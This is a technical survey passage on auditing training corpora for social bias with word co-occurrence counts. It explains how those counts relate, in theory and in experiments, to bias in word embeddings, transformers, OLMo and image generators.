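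In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) audited their corpus of the same name before releasing it. They looked for adjectives and adverbs that occurred in the same sentence as "he" or "she". For each word, they took the difference between its rates of co-occurrence with the two pronouns and multiplied it by the square root of the word's frequency, which keeps very rare words from dominating the list. The 15 words most associated with "he" included "military", "political", "guilty" and "criminal", and the 15 most associated with "she" included "little", "married", "sexual" and "emotional". They then averaged the sentiment of all the words that occurred with each pronoun and found no significant difference overall. A corpus can therefore describe men and women differently even when the average sentiment is about the same for both.

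For religion, "radical" was among the words most associated with "Muslim", and "rational" with "atheist". Average sentiment was highest around "Buddhist", followed by "Hindu", "Christian", "atheist" and "Muslim", and lowest around "Jew". Gao and colleagues suggest that the low score for "Jew" may reflect the word's historical use as an insult. They also warn that a word that often appears near a group's name doesn't necessarily describe the group. For example, the word most associated with "atheist" was "religious", presumably because people mention atheists when they discuss religion.

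For race, Gao and colleagues searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman", because "black" and "white" alone usually describe other things. "Unarmed", "civil" and "scary" headed the list for Black people. Average sentiment was −0.148 for Black, −0.114 for white, −0.028 for Asian and −0.024 for Hispanic people. All four are negative, and they think the phrases themselves may be the cause, because news reports often use phrases such as "an Asian man" to describe a suspect. Searching for these phrases may therefore have drawn in a disproportionate number of crime reports.

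Some later audits cover more groups or different questions. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) searched RedPajama for mentions of diseases near words for four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. This design was meant to make its counts comparable with earlier results on a language model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compared the percentage of words referring to particular groups in BERT's training text and in BabyLM, a much smaller corpus meant to resemble the language that children encounter. The proportions were broadly similar, but words for Black people and Muslims were much more common in the BERT corpus. Yet BabyLM had a higher rate of toxic and hateful sentences, which shows that counting how often a text mentions a group reveals little about what the text says.

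Keyword counts also miss text by people who don't name their group. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined African American Language, a variety of English, in 12 open pretraining corpora. The researchers had to label documents by their language, across more than 16 terabytes of compressed records. A search for "African American" would have found texts about the speakers, many of them written by other people.

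### Stereotypes in India

Most word lists for bias audits come from the United States. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, made a list for India. They paired names for regional and religious groups with words for things such as occupations, behaviour, food and clothing. They kept the pairs that occurred together in at least one sentence of IndicCorp-en, a corpus of 54 million sentences from Indian news and magazines, and dropped words that occurred with every group.

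Six annotators from different parts of India then judged whether each pair was a stereotype widely held in society, regardless of their own beliefs. Three of them judged every pair, and the other three judged only those that at least two of the first three had called stereotypes. All six recognised "Tamilian" and "mathematician" as a stereotype, five recognised "Muslim" and "butcher", and four recognised "Bihari" and "labourer". At least three annotators recognised only 15 of the 2,556 regional pairs and 52 of the 1,296 religious pairs.

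The researchers counted how often the two terms in each pair occurred in the same sentence in IndicCorp-en and in Wikipedia. The average count was lowest for pairs that no annotator called a stereotype, and it rose with the number of annotators who did. The trend was similar when they used normalised PMI, which adjusts for how common each word is, and when they counted only words within two tokens of the group's name.

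This is some of the best evidence that co-occurrence counts pick up stereotypes, because the judgements came from people rather than another count. But the top categories contain few pairs, so a handful of common ones can shift the average. In a related test with traits from a 1977 survey of students, one very frequent pair reversed the trend for religion in IndicCorp-en. The list also mixes stereotypes with facts about what words mean. All six annotators chose "Christian" with "missionary" and "Hindu" with "pandit", words that would occur together even in unprejudiced text.

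### Languages with grammatical gender

Translating a list of English pronouns isn't enough to count gendered words in Spanish, because speakers often leave out pronouns and every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for objects. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to label the words. The model lists the nouns and pronouns in a sentence, marks which of them refer to people, and gives the grammatical gender of each. The researchers then divide the number of masculine words for people by the number of feminine ones.

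In four Spanish datasets the ratio ranged from 4:1 to 6:1, but in English translations of the same texts it was between 1:1 and 3.5:1, so part of the imbalance must come from the language. Spanish traditionally uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, and the method counts *doctores* as male even when half of the doctors are women. Derner and colleagues consider this justified, because the convention makes women less visible and Spanish speakers can write *doctoras y doctores* instead. That is reasonable, but it means that Spanish and English ratios measure different things. Grammatical gender can also mislead in the other direction, since *persona* is feminine even when the person is a man.

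Counting pronouns can't reveal gender bias in Finnish text, because Finnish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she". *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of *Hän oli arka*, which can mean "He was timid" or "She was timid". An audit of Finnish would have to rely on names or on nouns such as those for "woman" and "man".

For Hindi, *BhashaKritika* (2025) provides hand-made word lists for caste, gender, race, region and religion. It uses them to test synthetic pretraining text in several styles, such as textbooks and blog posts. The test is WEAT rather than word counting, so the results are sensitive to which words are chosen and how frequent they are.

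### Where the counts go wrong

Rare words are the most obvious problem. If a word occurs near "she" three times and never near "he", its log ratio is infinite. This is common even in very large corpora. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, computed PMI differences for the Pile and found that only 42 percent of its distinct words occurred near both pronouns. A standard fix is to add a small constant to every count, but for rare words the constant then largely determines the score. With the 30 to 70 split of the invented corpus, adding 1 to the counts of 3 and 0 gives 2.23, the same score as "nurse", while adding one half gives 2.79. It is more honest to set a minimum frequency, as Valentini and colleagues did, or to publish the interval with the score, but both leave the researcher with little to report about rare occupations.

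The size of the window also affects the result. Bordia and Bowman scored every word in three small corpora, except gendered words and very common ones such as "the", and averaged the absolute scores. They did this first with a fixed window, which gives equal weight to the ten words on either side of the target, and then with an unlimited one, in which a word's weight shrinks by 5 percent with each step away. The average rose from 0.83 to 3.81 in the Penn Treebank and from 0.80 to 3.70 in WikiText-2, but only from 0.72 to 0.77 in a sample of news from CNN and the Daily Mail. The three corpora look similar under the fixed window but differ by as much as a factor of five under the unlimited one. Narrow windows capture words closely tied to the target, while wide ones reflect the topic of the passage. It is sensible to repeat the count with a second window, as Bhatt and colleagues did, and to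 distrust a result that doesn't hold under both.

Some matches are different words with the same spelling. Belem and colleagues point out that *he* is also a Spanish verb form meaning "I have", and that the Pile contains some Spanish. This may be one reason 66 percent of its distinct words occur near "he" and only 44 percent near "she". Belem and colleagues removed most foreign words from their vocabulary by checking it against an English dictionary and a language-identification program. But if the Spanish uses remain in the total for "he", they make every English word look slightly more female, because the formula divides by that total. The effect is probably small, since Gao and colleagues estimated that 97.4 percent of the Pile is English. Removing non-English documents before counting would avoid it.

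Gao and colleagues' list for "Buddhist" begins with "static", "final" and "private", which are keywords in the programming language Java, and also contains "udisplaycontext", which isn't an English word. These words probably come from program code that deals with the Buddhist calendar, since the Pile includes a large collection of software. Reading a sample of the matched passages would have revealed this at once.

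Pronoun counts can also mislead because "he" does not always refer to a man. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) ranked everyday actions by how often they occurred with men and women. In ukWaC, a corpus of British web pages, many phrases containing "do" came out as strongly masculine, presumably because writers used "he" for people in general. The paper's lists of the most masculine and most feminine actions in ukWaC shared no actions with the corresponding lists from Twitter. An audit of one source may therefore be a poor guide to another, and a corpus-wide average can hide large differences between its sources.

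Valentini and colleagues recommend expanding incomplete word lists with synonyms and other forms of each word, but the extra words may measure something else. Belem and colleagues recomputed their scores for the Pile with other pairs in place of "she" and "he". "Her" and "him" ranked words in much the same order as "her" and "his". The rankings from "aunt" and "uncle" did not match those from most other pairs, and the rankings from "wife" and "husband" were negatively correlated with those from several. A plausible reason for the negative correlations is that "husband" often appears in sentences about women, as in "her husband". Adding both "wife" and "husband" to a list of gendered terms could therefore cancel part of the signal. Pronouns also cover far more of the vocabulary. "She" and "he" gave a score for 46 percent of the English words examined, compared with 20 percent for "mother"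 and "father" and 8 percent for "queen" and "king".

Nearly all these measures assume two genders. In the multilingual survey, 68 percent of the studies represented only men and women, 17 percent included non-binary identities and 8 percent included transgender ones. The reasons are usually practical. Gao and colleagues left out "they" because they couldn't separate its singular use from the plural, and *Seeds of Stereotypes* cites a lack of data on disease rates among non-binary people. The formula for total variation distance already works with a third group, but someone would still have to identify the singular uses of "they", by hand or with a language model like the one Derner and colleagues used. Counting terms such as "non-binary" is easier, but it finds only passages that mention the identity explicitly.

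Co-occurrence counts also don't show whether a passage is hostile, neutral or admiring. Sentiment lists like the one Gao and colleagues used address this only crudely. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced them with classifiers trained to label how a text portrays a group.

The last difficulty is reporting bias, which is people's tendency to mention what is unusual and omit what readers already expect. People say "male nurse" because they assume that a nurse is a woman, so counting "male" near "nurse" can make a job stereotyped as female appear to lean male. Pronouns are less vulnerable because English grammar often forces a writer to choose one. Other stereotypes may never appear in words. The study of everyday actions also searched for 267,364 phrases from a collection of common-sense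 knowledge and found only 54 percent in ukWaC and 51 percent in the Twitter corpus, although some of the missing ones may be there in different wording.

Comparing counts with employment statistics can expose such distortions for occupations. No official figures exist for stereotypes, so researchers have to ask people. Bhatt and colleagues asked only about pairs that already occurred together in their corpus, so they could not find stereotypes missing from it. They recommend building future lists of stereotypes with the communities concerned. Such a list would describe a society's prejudices more fully, but a stereotype absent from the training text could reach a model only indirectly, through other associations.

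## What theory says about the link between counts and learned associations

Whether a model learns the skew that word counts show in its corpus depends on how training turns text into probabilities. An idealised model reproduces the counts exactly, but real models depart from them because they have to compress what they learn.

### A model that fits each context separately

Suppose a model has a separate set of adjustable probabilities for every context, so that changing its predictions in one context has no effect on the others. Let C(h) be the number of times a context h occurs in the corpus, and C(h,w) the number of times the token w follows it. If the model gives w the probability q(w|h), the penalties from all occurrences of h add up to

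$$L(h)=-\sum_w C(h,w)\log q(w\mid h)=C(h)\left[H(\hat p)+D(\hat p\,\|\,q)\right],\qquad \hat p(w\mid h)=\frac{C(h,w)}{C(h)}$$

H is the entropy of the observed shares, which the model can't change. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The total is therefore lowest when q(w|h) equals C(h,w)/C(h), the share of occurrences of h that are followed by w.

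In the earlier count table, "the nurse said" is followed by "she" 800 times and "he" 200 times. The average penalty is 0.500 when the model gives "she" a probability of 80 percent, and it rises to 0.693 at 50 percent and 0.640 at 95 percent, so training discourages both an even split and an exaggerated stereotype. Changing both counts to 500 before training would bring the probability of "she" to exactly 50 percent without changing any other context.

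Such a model would be useless for writing. Its context would be all the preceding text in the document, and because most long passages occur only once, it would nearly always give a single token a probability of 1. It would have no prediction for a passage that wasn't in the training text.

### Why real models depart from the counts

A real model shares its parameters across contexts, so its prediction after "the nurse said" also depends on what follows "the nurse whispered" in the training text and, to a lesser degree, on what follows "the doctor said". Other contexts influence the prediction most when a context is rare, because few training examples pull the prediction towards that context's own counts.

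Sharing information between contexts helps when they are similar and can hurt when they aren't. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on artificial n-gram models. Earlier work had proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model. But in the 2024 tests, when the next-symbol probabilities were arbitrary, transformers learned them less accurately than counting methods did, presumably because one context carried no information about another.

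A short context also rarely appears alone in training. "The nurse said" usually follows hundreds of other tokens, and the model is trained to predict the next token from all of them. If a model matched the corpus in every full context, its probability for "she" would average 80 percent across all occurrences of "the nurse said". That probability could still be different when the whole prompt is "The nurse said", because few documents begin that way.

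Nguyen (2024) measured this effect in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* by training two transformers on the same children's stories. One could use all the preceding text, and the other could use only the last token. Both models' predictions were closer to the counts for two-token sequences when the first token was common, but the restricted model's were much closer throughout. Both models did badly after rare tokens, which Nguyen attributes to a failure of optimisation.

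### Word embeddings as a compressed table of counts

For word embeddings, the link to counts can be derived mathematically. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) analysed the negative-sampling version of word2vec, a popular program for making embeddings. It gives each word two vectors, w for when the word is a target and c for when it is a context, meaning a word near the target. For every target-context pair that occurs in the corpus, the program draws k random contexts to make false pairs. It then adjusts the vectors so that σ(w·c), where σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ), estimates the probability that a pair is real.

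Suppose the corpus contains N pairs in total. A word w and a context c form a real pair C(w,c) times, and the expected number of false pairs is k·C(w)·C(c)/N. If the program can fit each pair separately, the argument about loss applies again, and the best estimate is the share of such pairs that are real:

$$\sigma(w\cdot c)=\frac{C(w,c)}{C(w,c)+k\,C(w)C(c)/N}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w\cdot c=\log\frac{C(w,c)\,N}{C(w)\,C(c)}-\log k=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

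The program never builds a table of PMI values, but its vectors multiply out to one, shifted by a constant. Levy and Goldberg call this implicit matrix factorisation. Subtracting the equation for "he" from the one for "she" removes log k and the frequency of w:

$$w\cdot(c_{she}-c_{he})=\log\frac{P(w\mid she)}{P(w\mid he)}$$

The right-hand side is the score that Bordia and Bowman computed from counts. For "nurse" in the invented corpus used earlier, it is 2.23. An embedding that fits perfectly therefore reproduces the corpus's co-occurrence bias exactly.

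Bias tests normally use the difference between the target vectors for "she" and "he", not their context vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that the result carries over if every context vector is the same multiple λ of the word's target vector:

$$\frac{w\cdot(she-he)}{\lVert she-he\rVert}=\frac{1}{\lambda\lVert she-he\rVert}\,\log\frac{P(w\mid she)}{P(w\mid he)}$$

The factor in front is the same for every word, so the projection ranks words in the same order as the count. The derivation also requires that w occurs near both pronouns, and that the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every pair and have not been rescaled to equal length.

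The standard software also breaks another assumption. The original word2vec draws its false contexts in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 0.75, so rarer words are drawn more often than their frequency alone would imply. This adds a quarter of log(C(she)/C(he)) to every unscaled score. In the invented corpus, where "she" and "he" are split 30 to 70, the shift is −0.21, so "nurse" drops from 2.23 to 2.02 and a neutral word looks slightly male.

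The number of dimensions matters more. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion cells, but two sets of 1,000-dimensional vectors contained only 379 million numbers. With 1,000 dimensions, word2vec's result was 6 to 7 percent off the best possible value of its training objective, and with 100 dimensions it was 8 to 39 percent off, depending on k. The objective gives more weight to frequent pairs, so the errors fall mainly on rare ones.

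These errors strengthen the gender associations of stereotyped words more than those of random words. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared each word's projection in Wikipedia embeddings with the value implied by the counts, using ten word pairs such as "she" and "he". For 200 randomly chosen words, the average size of the gender association was about the same in the corpus (0.125) and the embedding (0.119). For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 in the corpus to 0.450 in the embedding. "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative means female. The comparison relies on estimated constants, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but wrong constants should have distorted the results for the random words too.

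One explanation for why learned associations differ from word counts is that two words can end up close together in an embedding either because they occur together or because they occur near the same other words. When the vectors have too few dimensions to store every pair exactly, shared neighbours affect how close two words are. "Nurse" then becomes more strongly associated with women than its own counts with "she" and "he" would imply.

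### Removing the gender direction

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing gender from an embedding by subtracting each word's component along the gender direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out when this is equivalent to training on a balanced corpus. They call a corpus balanced for a list of pairs, such as "she" and "he", if every other word has the same table entry with both members of each pair. After the subtraction, w·(she − he) is zero for every other word's vector w. Because the context vectors are a multiple of the target vectors, w·(c_she − c_he) is also zero, so the two entries are equal.

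The proof needs the same perfect fit and unscaled vectors as before. It also requires removing every direction that the listed pairs span, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a single direction that summarised ten pairs. The proof covers only the listed pairs, so balancing a word between "man" and "woman" doesn't guarantee balance between "policeman" and "policewoman".

For word2vec, a word w is "balanced" between "she" and "he" when its two entries are equal, which happens when P(w|she) equals P(w|he). This makes the corpus-wide rate of the two pronouns the reference distribution. In the invented corpus, a balanced "nurse" would occur near "she" 30 percent of the time and near "he" 70 percent. Someone who wants equal shares would need a different target.

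The definition treats "queen" and "nurse" alike, so someone has to decide which words should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier to extend a hand-made list, and it added "wolf_cub" but not "godfather". With that list, the method preserved 80.0 percent of strongly gendered stereotyped analogies and only 16.5 percent of appropriate ones, the reverse of what they wanted. Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule for choosing words preserved 36.7 percent of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9 percent of the appropriate ones. *OSCaR* (2020) adds that projection can weaken valid links, such as the one between "pregnant" and "female", which a system may need to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

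Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested what gender bias remains in word embeddings after debiasing. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used a program to sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender lean with 99.9 percent accuracy before debiasing and 92.5 percent after. A second debiasing method, which trained an embedding to store gender in one coordinate and then dropped that coordinate, reduced the match only from 100 to 85.6 percent. A classifier trained on 1,000 words could still predict the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy after the first method and 96.5 percent after the second.

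This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only each word's relation to the listed pairs. "Nurse" may be equally close to "she" and "he" and still lie near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argue that this remaining structure is the more serious problem, because a program that screens résumés could learn to favour men from stereotyped words without using pronouns.

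Part of the clustering probably reflects topic. The most male words included "rookie", "training_camp" and "teammates", and the most female words included "mums", "bra" and "breastfeeding". A program could separate sport from clothing and motherhood without any information about gender. The experiment shows that someone can recover gender from the vectors, but it doesn't show that a system built on them would treat men and women differently.

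### How indirect association restores a skew

Balancing a word's direct counts may not remove its learned gender association, as a small invented example shows. "Nurse" and "midwife" each have two scores, one for occurring near "she" rather than "he" and one for occurring near "ward". All four scores start at 2. An editor then balances how often "nurse" occurs near each pronoun, which reduces its gender score to 0. A one-dimensional embedding can't store the new set of scores exactly, so it stores the fit with the smallest squared error. That fit gives "nurse" a gender score of about 0.9.

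| Word and score | Before the edit | After the edit | What the embedding stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, "she" over "he" | 2 | 0 | 0.89 |
| nurse, "ward" | 2 | 2 | 1.45 |
| midwife, "she" over "he" | 2 | 2 | 1.45 |
| midwife, "ward" | 2 | 2 | 2.34 |

"Nurse" keeps almost half of its original lean because it resembles "midwife" in its association with "ward", and the embedding carries over some of the female lean of "midwife". The edit also makes "midwife" less female, although its counts did not change. Even if the editor overcorrected and set the score for "nurse" to −1, the embedding would still give it 0.60. With two dimensions, the embedding could store all four scores exactly and the edit would work as intended. Real embeddings fall between these extremes, and Brunet and colleagues' experiments with deleted documents, described in a later section, also point to indirect association.

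Projection changes slightly more than balancing the counts for "she" and "he" does. It sets a word's gender component to zero and also lowers the association between any two words that lean the same way, by an amount proportional to the product of their components. Balancing the pronoun counts leaves the count for "nurse" near "midwife" unchanged. Since words still cluster after projection, they should cluster at least as clearly after only the pronoun counts are balanced.

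### How well n-gram counts describe transformers

No comparable formula exists for a full transformer, so researchers have compared its predictions with counts. Nguyen built 378 rules from the last seven tokens of the context. Each rule keeps some of these tokens, drops some and replaces some with a wildcard, then predicts the next token from what follows the resulting pattern in the training text. For a story containing "Roxy loved to climb", the model's top guess after "to" was "play". The best-matching rule, which allowed any token in place of "Roxy", gave the same guess.

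On unseen children's stories, the top prediction from the best of these rules matched the model's for 78 percent of tokens. The rule that backs off to the longest matching context agreed with the model for only 56.7 percent. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were about 68 and 43.9 percent. Much of a transformer's behaviour therefore resembles prediction from some simple count, but often not the count for the exact preceding words.

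These figures overstate how well the rules match the model, because Nguyen chose the best rule for each token after seeing the model's prediction. Nguyen stresses that this describes the model without explaining it. Agreement on the top guess is also a loose standard for bias, since a model that gives "she" a probability of 55 percent agrees with a count-based rule that gives it 95 percent. The average total variation distance between the model and the best rule was 0.27 on the stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. With distances that large, the model and the rule could still have very different pronoun ratios.

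Nguyen also trained five models on the same text in different orders. The models' predictions after common contexts were usually close to the counts for those contexts. When the models agreed, some rule usually described their predictions well, even if the context was rare. But they could also disagree after fairly common contexts, so counts alone don't determine what a model predicts.

The resemblance to simple counts is strongest early in training. In Nguyen's experiment, the model first moved towards rules that use up to four tokens of context and later away from them, while it kept moving closer to rules that use six or seven. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern with a test of 67 grammatical problems. At first, its small transformer did well and badly on much the same problems as a model that uses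 only word frequencies. It soon resembled models that use the preceding words but ignore their order, and then n-gram models, especially those based on pairs of words. The resemblance to n-gram models also peaked early and then declined.

A model can solve one of the problems by always preferring "he" or "she" to "himself" or "herself", a rule an n-gram model learns easily. Choshen and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts explain why the transformer did well on some problems early and worse later. They tested grammar, not stereotypes, but if models learn stereotypes in the same order, a simple link between an occupation and a pronoun would form before the model learns to use the rest of the passage.

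Newer evidence also links word frequencies in training text to the performance of trained models. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters on different corpora. They used cross-entropy to measure how closely the word frequencies of each corpus matched those of each of ten tests. On all ten, models tended to be more accurate when the match was closer.

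Corpora differ in many ways besides word frequency, so they also selected documents within one corpus, DCLM, to bring its word frequencies closer to those of seven tests. They kept between 20 and 100 percent of the documents and trained on 70 billion tokens each time. Accuracy on the seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in cross-entropy, with a correlation of −0.997 over five selection levels. Four other tests showed no such trend. This is good evidence that selecting text by its word counts can change a model in a predictable direction, but it doesn't show that the counts themselves caused the change, because choosing whole documents also changes the topics, phrasing and facts in the training text. None of the tests measured social bias.

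### Bias in n-gram models and transformers

Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, compared bias in n-gram models and transformers. They trained 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers on about 1.5 million sentences from each of three copies of Wikipedia, dated 2018, 2020 and 2024. The n-gram models used sequences of two, four or six words and three kinds of smoothing, which gives some probability to sequences absent from the corpus. The transformers varied in their number of layers and their attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens. Stereotyped sentences written by GPT-4o made up 0.02 or 0.07 percent of the training data for some versions.

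The test was CrowS-Pairs, scored here as a fraction, so the ideal is 0.50. These are the average scores without the added sentences:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| n-gram, add-one smoothing, 2 / 4 / 6 words | 0.51 / 0.41 / 0.26 |
| n-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing, 2 / 4 / 6 words | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Transformers, standard attention | 0.40 to 0.47 |
| Transformers, sparse attention | 0.44 to 0.49 |

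Kabir and colleagues conclude that n-gram models are sensitive to context length and that transformers are robust, since neither the number of layers nor the number of attention heads had a significant effect. The low scores of the longer n-gram models are probably an artefact of add-one smoothing, which gives every word the same probability after an unseen context. Most six-word sequences in the test would be missing from such a small corpus. Many pairs must therefore tie, and the scoring formula counts a tie as a preference for the anti-stereotype. Kneser-Ney smoothing breaks these ties by using shorter contexts, and the effect almost disappears when it is used.

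The transformers' scores near 0.50 may only mean that the models had learned little. Each model trained for 20 to 30 minutes, and BERT scored about 0.60 on the original version of the test. Kabir and colleagues found that scores deviated from 0.50 by an average of 0.027 with sparse attention and 0.054 with standard attention. But they describe sparse attention in the main text as a function that can give some tokens zero weight, and in the appendix as a window of two tokens, so it's unclear which design produced the smaller deviation.

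The added sentences affected the transformers more than the n-gram models, whose scores rose by at most about one percentage point. With standard attention, the transformer average rose from 0.42 to 0.48 at the smaller dose, but tripling the dose didn't raise it further. Most of the rise came from the 2018 text. At the full dose, its score had risen from 0.34 to 0.48, while the score for the 2020 text was 0.47, the same as at the start. If the effect is real, it fits the theory, because a thousand new sentences can shift shared parameters but alter few of the exact sequences that an n-gram model looks up.

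Kabir and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the training data, particularly its date. The three samples also differ in ways unrelated to their dates, such as average sentence lengths of 22, 29 and 15 words. In both types of model, stereotypes about sexual orientation scored highest, especially in transformers, and those about nationality scored lowest. The scoring may contribute to this because, unlike the original test, it includes the probability of the group words themselves, and a phrase such as "gay man" is probably more common than "straight man" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

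### What an edit to direct counts should do

Suppose someone balances how often "she" and "he" occur with "nurse", changes nothing else and trains a new model. If the model could fit every context separately, its pronoun predictions for "nurse" would match the new counts exactly. A model that shares parameters across contexts should move only part of the way, because sentences about midwives, receptionists and caregivers also affect its predictions for "nurse". Theory predicts the direction of the change, but not its size for a real corpus.

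The edit should work best after common phrases, where many examples pull the model towards the new counts, and worst for rare occupations, where predictions depend more on similar words. It should also have less effect in long passages. Changing what follows "the nurse said" need not change what follows "the nurse who had raised three daughters said", and a trained transformer relies more on longer contexts than it did early in training.

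The edit should also partly change the associations of words that nobody edited, as it did for "midwife" in the example. That may be desirable for other stereotyped occupations, but not for words such as "pregnant", whose link to women helps a model interpret a sentence. To remove the remaining skew, the editor could overshoot by making nurses mostly male in the text, or edit the related words as well. In contexts the model fits closely, overshooting would falsely teach it that most nurses are male. Editing related words requires someone to decide for each word whether its association with gender is a stereotype.

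## Comparing corpus counts with what models write

Because OLMo's training text is public, researchers can check directly whether the model follows the counts in its corpus. Earlier attempts to link training text to model bias had less text to study. Thaler and colleagues give the example of Cross-Care, a 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which examined disease associations in a limited corpus. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words for 220 occupations in Dolma, which supplied the 2.46 trillion training tokens of OLMo 7B, and compared the counts with what three versions of the model wrote about the same occupations.

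### Occupations in Dolma and in OLMo's output

For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues used WIMBD's search index to sample up to 100,000 Dolma documents that mention it. A program split the documents into sentences and looked for those containing both the occupation and a gendered word, such as "he", "husband" or "uncle". It assigned a text to a gender only if all its gendered words belonged to that gender, and discarded the rest.

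They then generated text with three models: the base model, an SFT version further trained on example answers, and an Instruct version also trained on preferences between answers. The base model completed 23 openings, of which 13 were neutral ("On a typical day, the [occupation]"), five flattering ("The highly capable [occupation] works") and five unflattering ("The negligent [occupation] fails at"). Each model wrote 50 texts for every occupation and prompt at each of four sampling settings. That comes to about one million texts per model and three million in all, although the paper gives a total of over 16 million.

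Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones in Dolma. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent. The corpus underrepresents women compared with American labour statistics. The table gives the average association score, which is the distance from equal shares, and the average change in women's share relative to Dolma.

| Text | Average association score | Change in women's share, in percentage points |
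|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B base | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 |

The base model's texts contained even fewer women than its training text, while both tuned models wrote about women much more often. The association score does not show this reversal because it ignores direction. Dolma and the Instruct model have the same average score, but Dolma leans male and the Instruct model mostly leans female. In architecture and engineering, women's share was about 19 percent in Dolma and about 70 percent in the Instruct model's texts.

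The paper's use of "amplification" can also confuse readers. Thaler and colleagues subtract women's share in Dolma from their share in the model's output and treat a positive result as amplification. By that definition, the base model "de-amplifies" women, even though its output skews more male than the corpus does.

Scores for whole sectors also need caution, because opposite leans within a sector seem to cancel out. Cleaning and maintenance scores only 0.02 in Dolma, although "homemaker", one of its four occupations, is 0.35 away from an even split. Without cancellation, "homemaker" alone should put the sector's average at 0.09 or more.

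### How much of the ordering survives tuning

Thaler and colleagues used Pearson's correlation coefficient to measure how closely the models follow Dolma. The coefficient is 1 if two sets of numbers, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The base model's share of women per occupation correlated strongly with Dolma's for every type of prompt and every sampling setting. The correlation was moderate to low for the tuned models.

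If women's share were 27 points higher in a model's texts than in Dolma for every occupation, the correlation between the two would still be perfect. The weaker correlation of the tuned models therefore means that they raised women's share much more in some occupations than in others. In the Instruct model, it rose by 52 points in the life and social sciences and 51 in architecture and engineering, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. Some sectors changed order. For example, engineering has a smaller share of women than food service in Dolma but a larger one in the Instruct model's texts. Tuning kept part of the old order, with construction and repair still among the least female sectors.

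Some of the difference between the base model and the tuned ones may come from the prompts. The base model completed openings, while the tuned models answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]." A profile of a specific person may call for a different mix of men and women than a sentence about a typical day. In a regression for each model, prompt type and sampling setting together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in women's share. But no model received both sets of prompts, so the regressions can't rule out an effect from switching between them. The SFT and Instruct models answered the same requests, and women's share was almost 17 points higher in the Instruct model, which had further training on preferences.

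### Whether the base model exaggerates its corpus

The base model's score of 0.35, against 0.25 for Dolma, looks like bias amplification. But a gap of this kind can also arise from comparing the wrong texts, as Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argue in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They studied Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions, and LAION, the public collection of captioned web images on which its developers trained it. For 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in generated images, *G*, with the percentage in training images whose captions mention the occupation, *T*. Amplification for one occupation is

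$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

which is positive when the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. They left out occupations that leaned one way in training and the other way in the output. With prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", the average was 12.57 percentage points.

The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5 percent of the training captions did, and they showed reporting bias. Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics and only 30 percent of the male ones. The effect on the comparison is clearest for engineers. Women made up 10 percent of the generated images of engineers, the same share as in the training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender. Those are the relevant training examples for a prompt that doesn't mention gender. Women made up 25 percent of all training images of engineers, so comparing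 the generated images with the full set makes the model appear to amplify the bias strongly.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were progressively closer to the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without explicit gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
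| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions state a gender, which the model followed 98 percent of the time, leaving little room for amplification. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05. Comparing similar texts removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification, but mismatched text doesn't explain all of it. Amplification for the prompt "A portrait photo of" was still 8.72 points under both restrictions.

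By the same formula, OLMo's rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is an amplification of about 10 points. Thaler and colleagues found this rise by comparing neutral openings with every kind of sentence that mentions the occupation, the same comparison that gave 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion.

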